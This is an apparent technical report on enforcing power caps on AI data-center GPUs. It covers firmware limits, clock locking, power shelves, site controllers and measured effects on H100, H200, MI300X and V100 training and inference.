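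Limits set in-band are lost when the server reboots or the driver unloads. The card then returns to its default limit, which Nvidia's *dcgmDevicePowerLimits_v1 Struct Reference* defines as the one in effect when the device boots. On Linux, the driver can unload whenever no program is using the GPU. An administrator can keep it loaded with persistence mode, but a reboot turns that off too.

Operators use a script to set the limit again each time a server starts. An owner who doesn't want the cap can remove it by restarting without the script. Even a cooperative owner could lose the cap on some machines by accident, for instance after a repair. DCMI's server-wide limit, by contrast, should survive a loss of power.

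A limit sent through the BMC may last longer. Lenovo tells technicians to record the GPU cap before replacing a server's system board and to re-enter it afterwards. This suggests that the board stores the cap, so the cap would survive a change of operating system.

### Default limits and cap floors

A GPU's minimum power limit determines how far a retrofit can slow it through the power limit alone. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 PCIe, the plug-in card version of the H100, gives a default limit of 350 watts and a minimum of 200. The card can also run from a weaker power connection, which lowers the default to 310 watts but leaves the minimum unchanged. The table also includes the three cards that Patel and colleagues tested and an accelerator card from Graphcore, a British chip company whose processor is not a GPU. Graphcore's *Key specifications* lists that card's limits.

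| Device | Default limit | Lowest limit | Lowest as share of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 PCIe | 350 W | 200 W | 57% |
| H100 PCIe, weaker power connection | 310 W | 200 W | 65% |
| A100 | 300 W | 150 W | 50% |
| RTX A5000 | 230 W | 100 W | 43% |
| RTX 6000 | 260 W | 100 W | 38% |
| GPU in Lenovo's server, set through the BMC | 700 W | 500 W | 71% |
| Graphcore card | 192 W | 132 W | 69% |

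The last two rows have the highest floors. Lenovo's floor is the lowest setting on a menu, and the GPU itself may accept a much lower limit. The default limit on Graphcore's card is not its maximum, since the owner can raise it to 252 watts. Even an authority that only told owners to leave such a card at its default would need to check that they had done so.

The firmware on the data-center GPUs in the table does not allow a deep cut in power. If the H100 PCIe and the A100 split their power between constant and dynamic parts in the same proportion as our illustrative GPU, the H100 would keep 79% of its clock speed at its 200-watt floor, and the A100 would keep 75% at its floor. These figures are rough, and programs that need little power would slow down less. But they suggest that the power limit alone could slow these cards by perhaps a quarter, but not by 90%.

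The same percentages may not hold for the chips now used for the largest training runs. The 700-watt H100 mounted eight to a board, its successors (the H200, B200 and B300) and AMD's MI300X each have their own range of power limits. For example, a floor of 200 watts would allow a far deeper cut on a 700-watt GPU than on a 350-watt card. Nvidia's cards report their minimum and maximum limits when queried, so a regulator could check the ranges with one machine of each type.

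The minimum power cap a GPU accepts depends on the vendor's choice as well as on physical limits. Patel and colleagues call the range of available caps narrow and recommend that vendors widen it. Vendors might be able to lower the minimum on installed cards with new firmware, but a card that kept its memory at full speed could still exceed a very low cap.

### Locked clocks

To keep a GPU's power below the lowest cap it accepts, an administrator can limit its clock instead. The nvidia-smi command sets a minimum and maximum frequency. On most Nvidia cards, according to Patel and colleagues, the arithmetic clock moves in steps of 15 megahertz. The A100's clock has a maximum of 1,400 megahertz and can go down to about 200, a seventh of full speed and much lower than the card's lowest power cap would normally take it. Our illustrative GPU would draw about 142 watts at a seventh of its clock,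 if its voltage stopped falling at 70%.

A clock limit also has the advantage of capping FLOP/s whatever program is running, because a GPU's arithmetic units can complete only a fixed number of operations in each clock cycle. A limit in watts has no fixed relation to speed. The clock limit mostly affects compute-bound work. When Patel and colleagues fixed the A100 at 1,200 megahertz, compute-bound programs slowed by 13% on average, and memory-bound ones by 1.6%.

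An administrator who fixes the clock gives up precise control of power. Two programs at the same clock can draw very different amounts of power, so an operator protecting a circuit would have to choose a clock that is safe for the most demanding program. Patel and colleagues call it slow and error-prone to imitate a low power cap with fixed clocks. Changing a fixed clock also takes longer than the hardware's own scaling, because software has to choose the frequency and send a command. This delay hardly matters for a limit that stays the same for months.

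Locking the clock requires the same administrator rights as setting a power limit and is no more permanent. A reboot, a driver reload or one short command clears the lock.

Memory has a separate clock, and limiting it would slow the memory-bound work that an arithmetic limit misses. Limiting the memory clock is harder on data-center GPUs. Patel and colleagues could not change it on the A100. According to Nvidia's manual, administrators of Hopper GPUs, the H100's generation, should use a command that takes effect only when the driver next starts.

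Nvidia's Rubin generation also lets an administrator lower the whole curve that relates clock speed to voltage by a chosen number of megahertz, within a range that depends on the GPU. The card then runs more slowly at every voltage. GPUs from before Rubin don't support this control.

### Power profiles and power smoothing

Vendors also supply ready-made combinations of settings. Nvidia calls its version workload power profiles and describes them as optimized configurations for data centers. An administrator can request several at once, but some have conflicting aims, so the card reports both the profiles requested and those it is enforcing. Switching profiles takes a software command and no new hardware. How much a profile slows the chip depends on the settings Nvidia chose, and since Nvidia designs profiles to make useful work more efficient, an authority shouldn't expect a large slowdown.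 A profile designed to slow computation is conceivable, but Nvidia would have to write it.

The manual's entry on the EDPp multiplier may be more relevant to outside control. This percentage apparently scales the card's peak electrical limit, and the manual states that nobody can configure it through NVML or nvidia-smi. An administrator of the operating system can therefore see the value but not change it with the usual tools. The manual reserves the feature for system administrators, so the owner presumably has another way to change it. Still, the entry shows that a GPU can have a power setting that ordinary in-band commands cannot change.

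Power smoothing keeps a GPU's power from falling below a chosen level, which is nearly the opposite of a cap, and limits how quickly the power rises and falls. It is useful because thousands of GPUs in a training run often start and stop their heaviest work together, and the swings can disturb a data center's power supply. In the manual's example, a module with a maximum of 1,000 watts and a floor of 50% draws at least 500 watts. Some of this power may not go to useful computation, so power readings at the data center could make the GPUs seem busier than they were. Smoothing also wears out the circuitry that provides it, and the card reports how much of its lifetime remains.

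### The power brake

The power brake is for emergencies. Another part of the server, such as the power supply, sends an electrical signal to the GPU, and the GPU slows down at once. According to Nvidia's *Field Value Enums*, the brake cuts the core clock by a factor of two or more. Graphcore's card responds to the same kind of signal by dropping its clock to a fixed 550 megahertz.

The signal arrives over a wire, so it doesn't depend on the operating system or a typed command. This makes it much faster than a BMC setting that a technician should read back after half a minute. If the clock falls before the voltage does, the signal saves less power than an equal clock cut through DVFS, at least at first. On our illustrative GPU, halving the clock at full voltage would reduce the power from 700 to 400 watts. If the voltage then fell to its minimum, the power would be 247 watts.

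The brake is either on or off. An authority could perhaps get an intermediate speed by switching it on and off repeatedly, but vendors designed it for brief use, and large training runs might handle the interruptions badly. The brake is useful because it works regardless of the clock speed the GPU's software has requested. An added device that held the signal on would slow the GPU without involving the operating system, but only until someone disconnected the device.

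GPUs keep working while the hardware power brake is active. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article about a server with H100s, describes users who notice poor performance and then find the brake listed as active in the GPU's log.

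## Power shelves, racks and whole data centers

Capping a large AI cluster chip by chip means setting and checking many limits. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. The electricity for those GPUs passes through far fewer devices on its way in. Each of the site's five buildings has four halls, and three main switchboards feed each hall, for a total of 60. Each main switchboard handles up to about 3 megawatts and feeds smaller switchboards and then power panels, which each supply up to 197.5 kilowatts to a group of racks. Capping power at one of these upstream points would need fewer controls, but most of the equipment there can only measure power or cut it off.

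### What a power shelf does

In the Open Compute Project's Open Rack design, a power shelf supplies direct current at about 50 volts to a metal bar at the back of the rack, and every server in the rack draws from that bar. *Open Rack V3 Power Shelf* (Keyhani, Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) specifies six plug-in power supplies of 3 kilowatts each. It counts on 15 kilowatts of output instead of 18, so that the rack keeps running if one supply fails.

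The supplies also measure power. *Open Rack V3 48V PSU Specification* (2022), a companion document by the same engineers, requires each supply to report its input power to within 3% when it carries more than a fifth of its full load. One wire signals a fault and another signals that the incoming power has failed. A monitoring module in the shelf collects the readings and passes them to the rack's management system.

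The module can control the supplies too. Oxide, which sells complete racks, has built its own controller for a shelf it calls "largely a passive backplane". According to Oxide's *Power Shelf and Controller*, the controller can turn individual supplies on and off, measure the whole rack's power and update the supplies' firmware.

Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which hold 72 GPUs, use a similar arrangement with much more power. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* lists eight power shelves for a rack that draws 125 to 135 kilowatts. Each shelf can deliver 33 kilowatts from six power supplies, according to Supermicro's *33kW Power Shelf*. For Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks, Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes a 110-kilowatt shelf with one controller.

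### Why a shelf cannot slow a rack down

Neither Open Rack document describes a command that sets a power cap in watts, although the full list of commands is in a separate register map and a manufacturer could add such a command. The designers wanted power "to flow naturally" without depending on software, and in 2020 they deleted a section on controlling the output voltage and current.

Even with such a command, a supply could not slow the servers by holding back current. The regulators next to each chip keep its voltage constant and draw whatever current that takes. A rack that uses 12 kilowatts at 50 volts draws 240 amps. If the shelf limited the current to 200 amps, the voltage on the bar would fall, and the regulators would draw more current to compensate, lowering the voltage further. The servers would soon lose power and any unsaved work.

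The specification therefore treats an overload as a fault. A 3-kilowatt power supply may average more than 3.3 kilowatts for ten seconds, or more than 3.6 kilowatts for a tenth of a second. After that it lowers its output by 3 volts, waits 6 milliseconds so that the rack's backup batteries can take over, and turns off. It then tries to restart every five seconds.

Turning off some of the supplies doesn't slow the servers either. If six supplies share a load of 12 kilowatts, each delivers 2. If a controller turns off three, the other three must deliver 4 kilowatts each, and they shut down after a tenth of a second. In an NVL72 rack, Nvidia's *Power Supply Replacement* allows a technician to replace a supply as long as at least four shelves are fully working, so an operator could turn off four of the eight shelves without affecting the GPUs. Turning off a fifth would leave 99 kilowatts for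 a rack that needs at least 125.

Removing supplies could still enforce a cap indirectly. An Open Rack shelf can run with fewer than six supplies if blank panels fill the empty slots. With four, it can deliver 12 kilowatts, and the supplies start to shut down above 13.2. The owner would have to cap the GPUs low enough to stay under that limit or risk a crash. An inspector would not need to check the GPU settings, because the owner would have a strong reason to maintain them. But the limit can only be set in steps of 3 kilowatts, and the rack has no spare supply unless the owner caps its power even lower. The owner could also put the missing supplies back without tools, so the inspector would need seals or frequent visits.

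Backup batteries make metering harder. To reduce peak demand, an operator can set a rack to run on its batteries for a fixed time. The power supplies lower their voltage, and the batteries carry the load until the time runs out or about two minutes of charge remain. During that time, a meter upstream shows much less power than the servers are using. The batteries have to recharge afterwards, so an average over a day would still be roughly right.

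### How a site-wide cap works

A controller has to act on the servers and GPUs inside a rack to slow it without crashing it. Large operators built systems for this well before the current AI clusters. Facebook (now Meta) described Dynamo in 2016, and Google described Thunderbolt in 2020. Microsoft researchers proposed POLCA, for clusters that run language models, in 2023. The basic design has changed little. Meters measure the power at several points, and a controller divides the available power among the servers. The servers enforce their shares, and a breaker trips if these controls fail.

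Accurate power measurements can be hard to get. Ardestani and colleagues found that the readings from the racks' own power supplies were consistently too high, so Meta corrects them with sensors at the power panels. Small errors matter in a large data center. If every meter at a 150-megawatt site read 3% too low, the site could draw an extra 4.5 megawatts unnoticed, enough to power about 2,500 more GPUs and their share of the other equipment.

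The controller also has to respect a limit at every level. For one of Meta's main switchboards, the condition is

$$h + \sum_k q_k(p_k) \le C$$

where *C* is the switchboard's capacity, *h* the power used for cooling, and *q<sub>k</sub>(p<sub>k</sub>)* the power that rack *k* draws when its GPUs have the limit *p<sub>k</sub>*. The same condition applies to each smaller switchboard and panel, without the cooling term. Meta plans for 2.7 megawatts of computing and 0.3 of cooling per switchboard, but on hot days cooling has briefly needed more than Meta planned for, which leaves less for the GPUs.

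The rule for dividing the budget strongly affects how much of it AI work receives. Nieuwsma and Wilde, in *Power capping of heterogeneous systems*, present a prototype from Hewlett Packard Enterprise that sets one cap for a whole supercomputer. Their example system has 1,536 CPU servers, which accept limits from 350 to 925 watts, and 2,560 servers with four GPUs each, which accept 764 to 2,754. At full power, all the servers together may draw 8.47 megawatts. Nieuwsma and Wilde calculated how different rules would divide half of that:

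| Rule | Each CPU server | Each GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number of watts to every server's minimum | 775 W | 1,189 W |
| Give every server the same share of its range | 517 W | 1,343 W |
| Subtract the same number of watts from every server's maximum, down to its minimum | 350 W | 1,444 W |

The GPU servers keep between 43% and 52% of their maximum power under the same system-wide cap. If the owner turned off the CPU servers, each GPU server could use about 1,650 watts, or 60% of its maximum. An authority that capped only the site's total power would leave this choice to the owner.

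Nvidia's Domain Power Service (DPS) is a recent example of how the limits reach the GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Redfish API*, DPS logs in to each server's BMC with a username and password and sets separate limits for components such as the GPUs and CPUs. In the documentation's example for an eight-GPU H100 server, the limits are 10,200 watts for the whole server, 5,600 for its GPUs and 700 for its CPUs. These figures are very close to the ones assumed earlier. On this model, then, the BMC can pass a server-wide reduction on to the GPUs.

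Each GPU in the example also has a range of 200 to 700 watts, which would allow a much deeper cut than the plug-in H100's firmware does. At 200 watts, the illustrative GPU from the previous section keeps between 34% and 55% of its clock speed. The example range for a GB200 module, which combines GPUs and a CPU, is 1,500 to 3,000 watts.

A related Nvidia feature, Power Reservation Steering, manages power for groups of servers that share a power feed. According to Nvidia's *Concepts and Components*, each group has a power budget, and a central program on the cluster's head node repeatedly collects readings and adjusts the power allocation. Nvidia still offers DPS only as an early preview to selected customers and warns others against using it in production. The commercial purpose of DPS is to get more computing from a fixed power supply. Nvidia projects that its power-management software, combined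 with better planning, could fit up to 40% more Rubin GPU capacity into the same power budget.

### Late and failed commands

A controller that works through BMCs is fairly slow. Nieuwsma and Wilde report that Redfish can change caps several times a minute, but usually not within a second. They consider this acceptable because the average supercomputer job runs for over an hour.

Such a controller is too slow for some electrical faults. If the load on an Open Rack supply is 15% too high, the controller has ten seconds to bring it down, which may be enough. If the load is 25% too high, the supply can carry it for only a tenth of a second. An operator who runs close to the limit therefore also needs a faster local mechanism, such as the GPU's power brake. *Power Throttling of High Performance Computing (HPC) Platform Components* (2023) describes a more selective version, though it is a patent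 application and not evidence that anyone has built one. When a supply is overloaded, the server's BMC slows some accelerators more than others, in an order that can depend on a policy or a licence.

When a command fails, the old limit most likely stays in place. This is harmless if the command was meant to raise the limit, but if it was meant to lower it, the servers continue to draw too much power until the controller tries again or a breaker trips. The Hewlett Packard Enterprise prototype checks that each server has received its cap. It also returns an error if the requested total is lower than the sum of the servers' minimum limits, which is 2.49 megawatts in the example, or 29% of the maximum. The successor that Nieuwsma and Wilde plan could turn servers off in that case.

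Operators generally want equipment to keep running when its controls break. The Open Rack specification requires the power system to work normally if the shelf's monitoring module fails, so the owner could presumably remove the module and lose only the readings. An authority would probably prefer servers that fall back to a low limit when they lose contact with the controller.

### One slow GPU

Large training runs are usually synchronous. Every GPU works on its part of a step, and then all of them exchange results before any can start the next step. A GPU that finishes late makes all the others wait.

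Suppose each step of a job on 10,000 GPUs takes eight seconds of computing and two of communication. If a power cap slows just one GPU to 75% of its clock speed, that GPU's computing takes 10.7 seconds. The step then takes 12.7 seconds instead of 10, and the entire job loses 21% of its speed.

For this reason, Ardestani and colleagues found it ineffective to let individual GPUs and racks manage their own power during large training runs. When a panel or switchboard approaches its power limit, Meta lowers the cap on all the GPUs below it. A job that spans many panels may still have to run at the speed of the most restricted one. Meta can raise the cap for the whole job only as far as the panel with the least headroom allows, so the job's GPUs can't use spare power on other panels.

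If an outside cap fails on a few GPUs in a synchronous job, the owner gains almost nothing unless they move those GPUs into a separate job, because otherwise they still wait for the capped ones. An authority could also slow a huge run by capping a small part of it, but only until the owner noticed the slow machines and removed them.

### Power swings and smoothing

Synchronous training also causes the swings that power smoothing is meant to reduce. In an ordinary data center, some servers are busy while others are idle, so total power stays fairly steady. In a training run, all the GPUs pause at the same time to communicate, and *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power then falls by about 80% almost instantly.

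*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that if an H100's power draw swings between 700 watts and about 100, and 10% of the power is lost in conversion, the load on the grid swings by 667 watts per GPU. For a site with 100,000 GPUs in perfect step, the swing is 66.7 megawatts. The swings can repeat anywhere from once a second to once every few tens of seconds. According to *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026), sudden changes in demand can set off vibrations that damage generator shafts.

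Because of these swings, a site-wide cap needs a stated averaging period. A GPU that alternates between 700 watts for eight seconds and 100 watts for two seconds averages 580 watts. A cap of 600 watts per GPU, averaged over a minute, would not slow it. A breaker or a cap with a much shorter averaging period would respond to the 700-watt peaks.

Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes several features that smooth the swings. At the start of a job, a controller sends the GPUs a low power cap and raises it slowly enough for the grid to follow. During the job, capacitors in the power shelves charge when the GPUs need little power and discharge when they need a lot. If the job stops suddenly, a "power burner" in each GPU keeps drawing power and then tapers off. Operators can adjust the settings through nvidia-smi or Redfish.

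In Nvidia's own test, power shelves with capacitors cut a rack's peak draw from the grid by 30% while it trained a language model. The capacitors hold 65 joules per GPU, enough to cover a 600-watt gap for only about a tenth of a second, so they can't bridge a pause of several seconds. The burner can bridge a pause that long, but like the minimum power level described earlier, it makes the GPUs seem busier than they are.

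The capacitors and the burner are of little use as a cap because they don't change the GPUs' peak speed. The gradual start is more relevant because it shows that the newest racks can already receive a series of changing power caps and apply them to a whole job at once.

Other proposals smooth power in the power supply or through job scheduling. EasyRider is a rack-level power supply that spreads changes of a few milliseconds over 30 seconds or more, and the active-filter design also works inside the power supply. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (Zhu, Tian and Xu, 2026) describes a method that needs no extra hardware. It delays the start of separate training jobs by about two seconds on average so that one job's peaks coincide with another's troughs. In numerical tests, this reduced the standard deviation of the power by 46.6%. The method needs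 several independent jobs, so it would not help a site that devotes all its GPUs to one.

### Where to place the cap

The table compares the possible control points at a site the size of Meta's. Meta puts two GPUs in each server and 36 in each rack. The number of shelves is based on an assumed eight for every 72 GPUs, as in Supermicro's racks. The number of panels is the minimum that could supply the 60 switchboards' computing load.

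| Control point | Number | What it can do | If the control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 83,000 | Hold any limit within its range | One GPU runs at full speed |
| Server BMC | About 41,500 | Set limits for the GPUs and CPUs in a server | Two GPUs run at full speed |
| Power shelf | About 9,200 | Measure power, disconnect supplies | The servers keep running, or the rack loses power |
| Power panel | At least 840 | Measure and disconnect a group of racks | An overload goes unnoticed, or several racks lose power |
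| Main switchboard | 60 | Measure and disconnect about 3 megawatts | An overload goes unnoticed, or a third of a hall loses power |
| Site controller | One or a few | Set limits on every server and GPU | The old limits stay, or the whole site runs uncapped |

The site controller looks the most convenient, since it offers fine control from a single place. But the owner runs this software and could also change the same settings at each server. Securing it would achieve little unless the BMCs and GPUs accepted commands only from the controller.

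It is probably better for the owner to set the GPU limits and the authority to check the result at the switchboards. Only 60 meters would then need protection, instead of 83,000 GPUs, and a breaker could back up the meters. The main weakness is that a switchboard also feeds CPU servers, storage, network equipment and cooling. At their maximum of 1,200 watts each, Meta's GPUs would draw about 100 of the site's 150 megawatts. An owner who had to reduce the total could move some of the other work to another site and use the freed power for the GPUs.

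## Measured effects on training, inference and energy

Capping a GPU at a little over half of its rated power cuts its training speed by 4% to 39%, depending on the chip and the model. At 200 watts, the lowest cap tested on Nvidia's H100 and H200, training speed falls by 43% to 76%. The effect on inference varies even more. A cap at 40% of rated power has almost no effect on an H200 generating a single short answer, but it can cut the output of a heavily loaded H200 by nearly half.

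Much of the recent evidence comes from three 2026 studies of capped H100s and H200s by researchers at the Erlangen National High Performance Computing Center in Germany. The studies support one another but are not fully independent.

### Training on the H100, H200 and MI300X

The broadest of the three is *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), by Mayr and colleagues. They tested four GPUs in each of three types of server, with Nvidia's H100, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X, and raised the power cap in steps of 100 watts from 200 watts to the rated 700 (750 for the MI300X). Their main training workload was Llama 3 8B, Meta's open language model with 8 billion parameters. They continued its pre-training on about 30 million tokens (words or parts of words) of English text. They also trained two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-L/16, and the image generator Stable Diffusion v2.

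Without a reduced cap, each H100 processed 30,271 tokens per second. Cutting the cap by 43%, to 400 watts, reduced throughput by 18%, to 24,853 tokens per second. At 200 watts, throughput fell to 9,699 tokens per second, less than a third of full speed.

Power caps slowed the H200 more than the H100. The two chips have the same arithmetic units and rated power, but the H200's memory is about twice as fast. At 700 watts, the H200 processed 34,107 tokens per second, 13% more than the H100. At 400 watts, it processed only 22,286, or 65% of its full speed, and was 10% slower than the H100. It was also slower at 200 watts. A buyer who expects to run under a tight cap would therefore do slightly better with the H100, at least for this model.

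At 400 watts, the MI300X kept 78% of its speed on Llama but only 61% on the two image classifiers. Under lower caps, the GPUs drew more power than the setting allowed, and at a nominal 200 watts they still trained Llama at 55% of full speed. Mayr and colleagues also found the MI300X much slower than either Nvidia chip at full power despite its strong specifications, which they blame on immature software. The MI300X results may therefore reflect AMD's software in early 2026 more than the hardware.

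### Arithmetic and memory compete for the same watts

In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) investigated why the two Nvidia chips respond so differently. They ran two small test programs on 16 GPUs of each type, 50 times per GPU at every cap from 200 to 700 watts. One multiplies large matrices and is compute-bound. The other does little arithmetic on a large amount of data, so it is memory-bound. Real training falls between the two.

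The matrix program drew as much power as the cap allowed. Its performance rose steeply as the cap increased from 200 to 400 watts, but by only about 10% for each additional 100 watts between 500 and 700. At the same cap, the H100 was slightly faster than the H200, because the H200's memory used more of the power and left less for arithmetic. The memory clock stayed the same on both chips at every cap, so the entire reduction in power came from the arithmetic units.

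On the memory-bound program the difference between the chips was larger:

| | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw at full memory speed | about 350 W | about 550 W |
| Most power that the memory drew | 120 W | 220 W |
| Caps that slowed the program | none tested | 300 W and below |
| Actual draw under a 200 W cap | within the cap | about 250 W |

The H100 moved data at full speed even with a 200-watt cap. Under the same cap, the H200's controller lowered the arithmetic clock to 345 megahertz, the slowest it supports, but the chip still drew 250 watts because only the memory was left to slow down.

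These tests used double-precision arithmetic, which scientists need but AI developers mostly don't, so the exact figures may not apply to AI training. Ujeniya and colleagues therefore also trained ViT-L/16 on single GPUs. The H100 and H200 were about equally fast at 400 watts. The H200 was faster above that and the H100 was faster below it, which agrees with what Mayr and colleagues measured on four GPUs.

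The values in the matrices also affect power draw, because random data make the circuits switch more often than constant data. Ujeniya and colleagues saw differences of up to 100 watts between runs of the same program on different data. They used random data throughout, so the caps probably slowed their programs more than they would slow programs with more regular data.

### The older 60% result

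The idea that operators can cap GPUs with little loss of performance goes back to work at a supercomputing center at MIT, mostly on Nvidia's V100, a 250-watt GPU from 2017. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022), by McDonald, Li and colleagues, reported that pre-training BERT, an early language model, took 8.5% longer with a cap of 150 watts, or 60% of the maximum, and used 12.3% less energy. They also found energy savings on two related models. A 200-watt cap left the training time almost unchanged but saved less energy.

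If energy fell to 87.7% while the time rose to 108.5%, average power fell to 87.7 / 108.5, or 81% of its uncapped level. The cap was 40% below the maximum but reduced the actual draw by only 19%, because part of the cut removed power that the job was not using. The capped GPUs can't have averaged more than 150 watts, so they must have averaged less than about 186 watts without the cap.

The same center later applied a 60% cap to many ordinary users' jobs. *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (Zhao, Samsi and colleagues, 2024) compared 19,676 capped jobs with more than 100,000 uncapped ones. The capped jobs drew 10.1 watts less per GPU on average and ran 4.8 °C cooler. But the caps were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of work. When the researchers matched each job with a similar job from the other group, the differences shrank to about 4.6 watts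 and between 2.0 and 2.6 °C. For jobs that kept the GPU busy more than 70% of the time, the differences were 10 to 12 watts and 2.7 to 5.0 °C.

Lowering the power cap by 100 watts, to 150, reduced power draw by only 5 or 10 watts because the average job drew only 70 watts. Three-quarters of the jobs averaged less than 95, so the cap seldom limited them. Zhao and colleagues report minimal impact on users, which is believable, but it mainly shows that a shared academic computer is often half idle. Companies that train large models try hard to avoid idle capacity. The researchers hope the lower temperatures will make GPUs last longer, which they might, but the study did not measure failures.

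The paper also reports controlled tests on BERT, ResNet-50 and DimeNet, a model for molecules. At 200 watts, all three lost less than 5% of their speed and used 10 to 20% less energy. At 100 watts, they lost 30 to 40% of their speed. The paper reports energy savings of 40 to 60% at 100 watts, but the upper figure can't be right if the cap held. A GPU that goes from 250 watts to 100 uses at least 40% as much power. At 70% of its speed, it takes 1.43 times as long, so its energy use can fall by at most 43%.

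Zhao and colleagues mention a similar experiment at the Flatiron Institute, a research institute in New York, which lowered the power cap on GPUs from 400 watts to 225 (56%) and kept 90% of their performance. Together these results suggested that capping GPUs at 60% of full power saves energy and reduces speed by less than a tenth. The newer measurements don't support this as a general rule, since a 57% cap reduces training speed by 4 to 18% on the H100 and by 25 to 35% on the H200.

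### The training results together

In the table, "full speed" and "full energy" mean a GPU's speed and energy use at its highest power limit. The V100 rows come from the MIT work and the rest from Mayr and colleagues. The energy figures for the H100 and H200 are calculations that assume each GPU drew exactly its cap. If the GPU drew less than 700 watts at its highest setting, the true saving was smaller. A dash marks cases where this assumption looks too weak to use. For example, the H100 did not quite reach 700 watts on ViT-L/16.

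| GPU | Training workload | Cap | Share of rated power | Throughput retained | GPU energy per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 3 8B | 400 W | 57% | 82% | about 70% |
| H100 | Llama 3 8B | 200 W | 29% | 32% | about 89% |
| H200 | Llama 3 8B | 600 W | 86% | 93% | about 93% |
| H200 | Llama 3 8B | 400 W | 57% | 65% | about 87% |
| H200 | Llama 3 8B | 200 W | 29% | 26% | about 109% |
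| MI300X | Llama 3 8B | 400 W | 53% | 78% | – |
| H100 | ViT-L/16 | 400 W | 57% | 85% | – |
| H100 | ViT-L/16 | 200 W | 29% | 38% | – |
| H200 | ViT-L/16 | 400 W | 57% | 72% | about 80% |
| H200 | ViT-L/16 | 200 W | 29% | 24% | about 117% |
| MI300X | ViT-L/16 | 400 W | 53% | 61% | – |
| H100 | ResNet-50 | 400 W | 57% | 96% | – |
| H100 | ResNet-50 | 200 W | 29% | 57% | – |
| H200 | ResNet-50 | 400 W | 57% | 75% | – |
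| H200 | ResNet-50 | 200 W | 29% | 30% | – |
| MI300X | ResNet-50 | 400 W | 53% | 61% | – |
| V100 | BERT | 200 W | 80% | almost 100% | about 85% |
| V100 | BERT | 150 W | 60% | 92% | 88% |
| V100 | BERT, ResNet-50, DimeNet | 100 W | 40% | 60–70% | at least 57% |

The 150-watt cap on BERT appears to save less energy than the 200-watt cap, probably because the two rows come from different papers. In the 2022 experiments, the 150-watt cap saved more.

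Lowering the power cap on the Nvidia chips slows them only a little at first, then much more. The H100 training Llama loses about 6 percentage points of speed for each 100 watts removed between 700 and 400 watts, and about 25 points for each 100 watts removed between 400 and 200. These results are close to those of the illustrative GPU described earlier, which keeps 79% of its clock speed at 400 watts and 34% at 200 if its voltage stops falling. The H200 keeps less of its speed than that GPU at both caps because its memory leaves fewer watts for arithmetic.

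As the power cap is lowered, energy per token falls at first, because power drops faster than speed. It rises again when the GPU becomes so slow that the power it draws regardless of its clock is spread over very few tokens. The most efficient cap lies between these extremes and depends on the workload. Among the caps that Mayr and colleagues tried on the H100, 300 watts was the most efficient for ResNet-50, Stable Diffusion and language-model inference, and 400 watts was the most efficient for ViT-L/16 and Llama pre-training. On the H200, the most efficient cap was somewhat higher, and energy use differed less between high caps.

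An operator who wants to save energy would therefore cap these chips at around 300 to 500 watts. At 200 watts, an H200 training Llama uses more energy per token than it does with no cap, so anyone who asks for a limit that low wants to slow the chip down.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases, which power caps affect very differently. During prefill the model reads the whole prompt, and during decode it produces the answer one token at a time.

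An H200 can do up to 989 trillion operations per second and read 4.8 trillion bytes per second from its memory, or about 206 operations per byte. A program is compute-bound if it does more arithmetic than that on each byte and memory-bound if it does less. To produce one token with a model that has 4 billion parameters of two bytes each, the GPU must read all 8 billion bytes, which takes at least 1.7 milliseconds. It does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, and these 8 billion operations would take about 0.008 milliseconds at full speed, so the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time.

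In prefill, the GPU processes thousands of prompt tokens together, so it uses each parameter thousands of times after reading it once. The arithmetic then takes longer than the reading, and prefill behaves much like training.

*Rethinking the Energy Bill of Large Language Model Inference*, an article on the website of the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, reports that a 700-watt H200 GPU draws only 137 to 290 watts during decode, so caps from 280 to 700 watts changed throughput by less than 3% and saved no energy. It calls power capping the wrong tool for the phase in which AI services spend most of their time.

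Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tested five models of about 4 billion parameters on one H200 for *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, the third of the Erlangen papers and the study behind the article. Some of the models store data for every token of earlier text, while others condense most of that text into a summary of fixed size. With one request at a time and answers of 1,000 tokens, the GPU drew between 150 and 215 watts under every cap. Its clock usually stayed near 1,830 megahertz, even with the cap at 280 watts.

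The paper reports a range of 147 to 292 watts for light decode, with an exception, omitted from the article, for large batches that run for many thousands of tokens. Servers usually process requests in batches so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. Batching up to 32 requests had little effect on the result as long as the answers stayed around 1,000 tokens. In large batches with much longer runs, the GPU must also read a growing store of earlier text for every request at every step. Power then approached 700 watts in the models that store data for every token, and a 280-watt cap cut their throughput by up to 44%. A model that mostly uses a fixed-size summary kept its speed.

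Decode was already a light load, and the software made its measured power draw even lower. Ma and colleagues ran the software in a mode where the CPU launches each small piece of work separately, and with 1,000-token answers the GPU was busy less than half the time. They expect faster execution methods, which remove these gaps, to bring the power draw closer to the cap. Commercial services have good reason to use such methods, so their decode is probably more sensitive to caps than these figures imply.

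Mayr and colleagues measured a server under a heavier load by running inference on Llama 3 8B with different software and the largest batch that stayed stable. The cap had about as large an effect as in training. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the only results here from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The results come from running a 27-billion-parameter model on two RTX PRO 6000 cards, which have a 600-watt limit and a cheaper type of memory than the H200.

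| GPU | Inference workload | Cap | Share of rated power | Throughput retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 3 8B, largest stable batch | 400 W | 57% | 84% |
| H100 | Llama 3 8B, largest stable batch | 200 W | 29% | 36% |
| H200 | Llama 3 8B, largest stable batch | 400 W | 57% | 75% |
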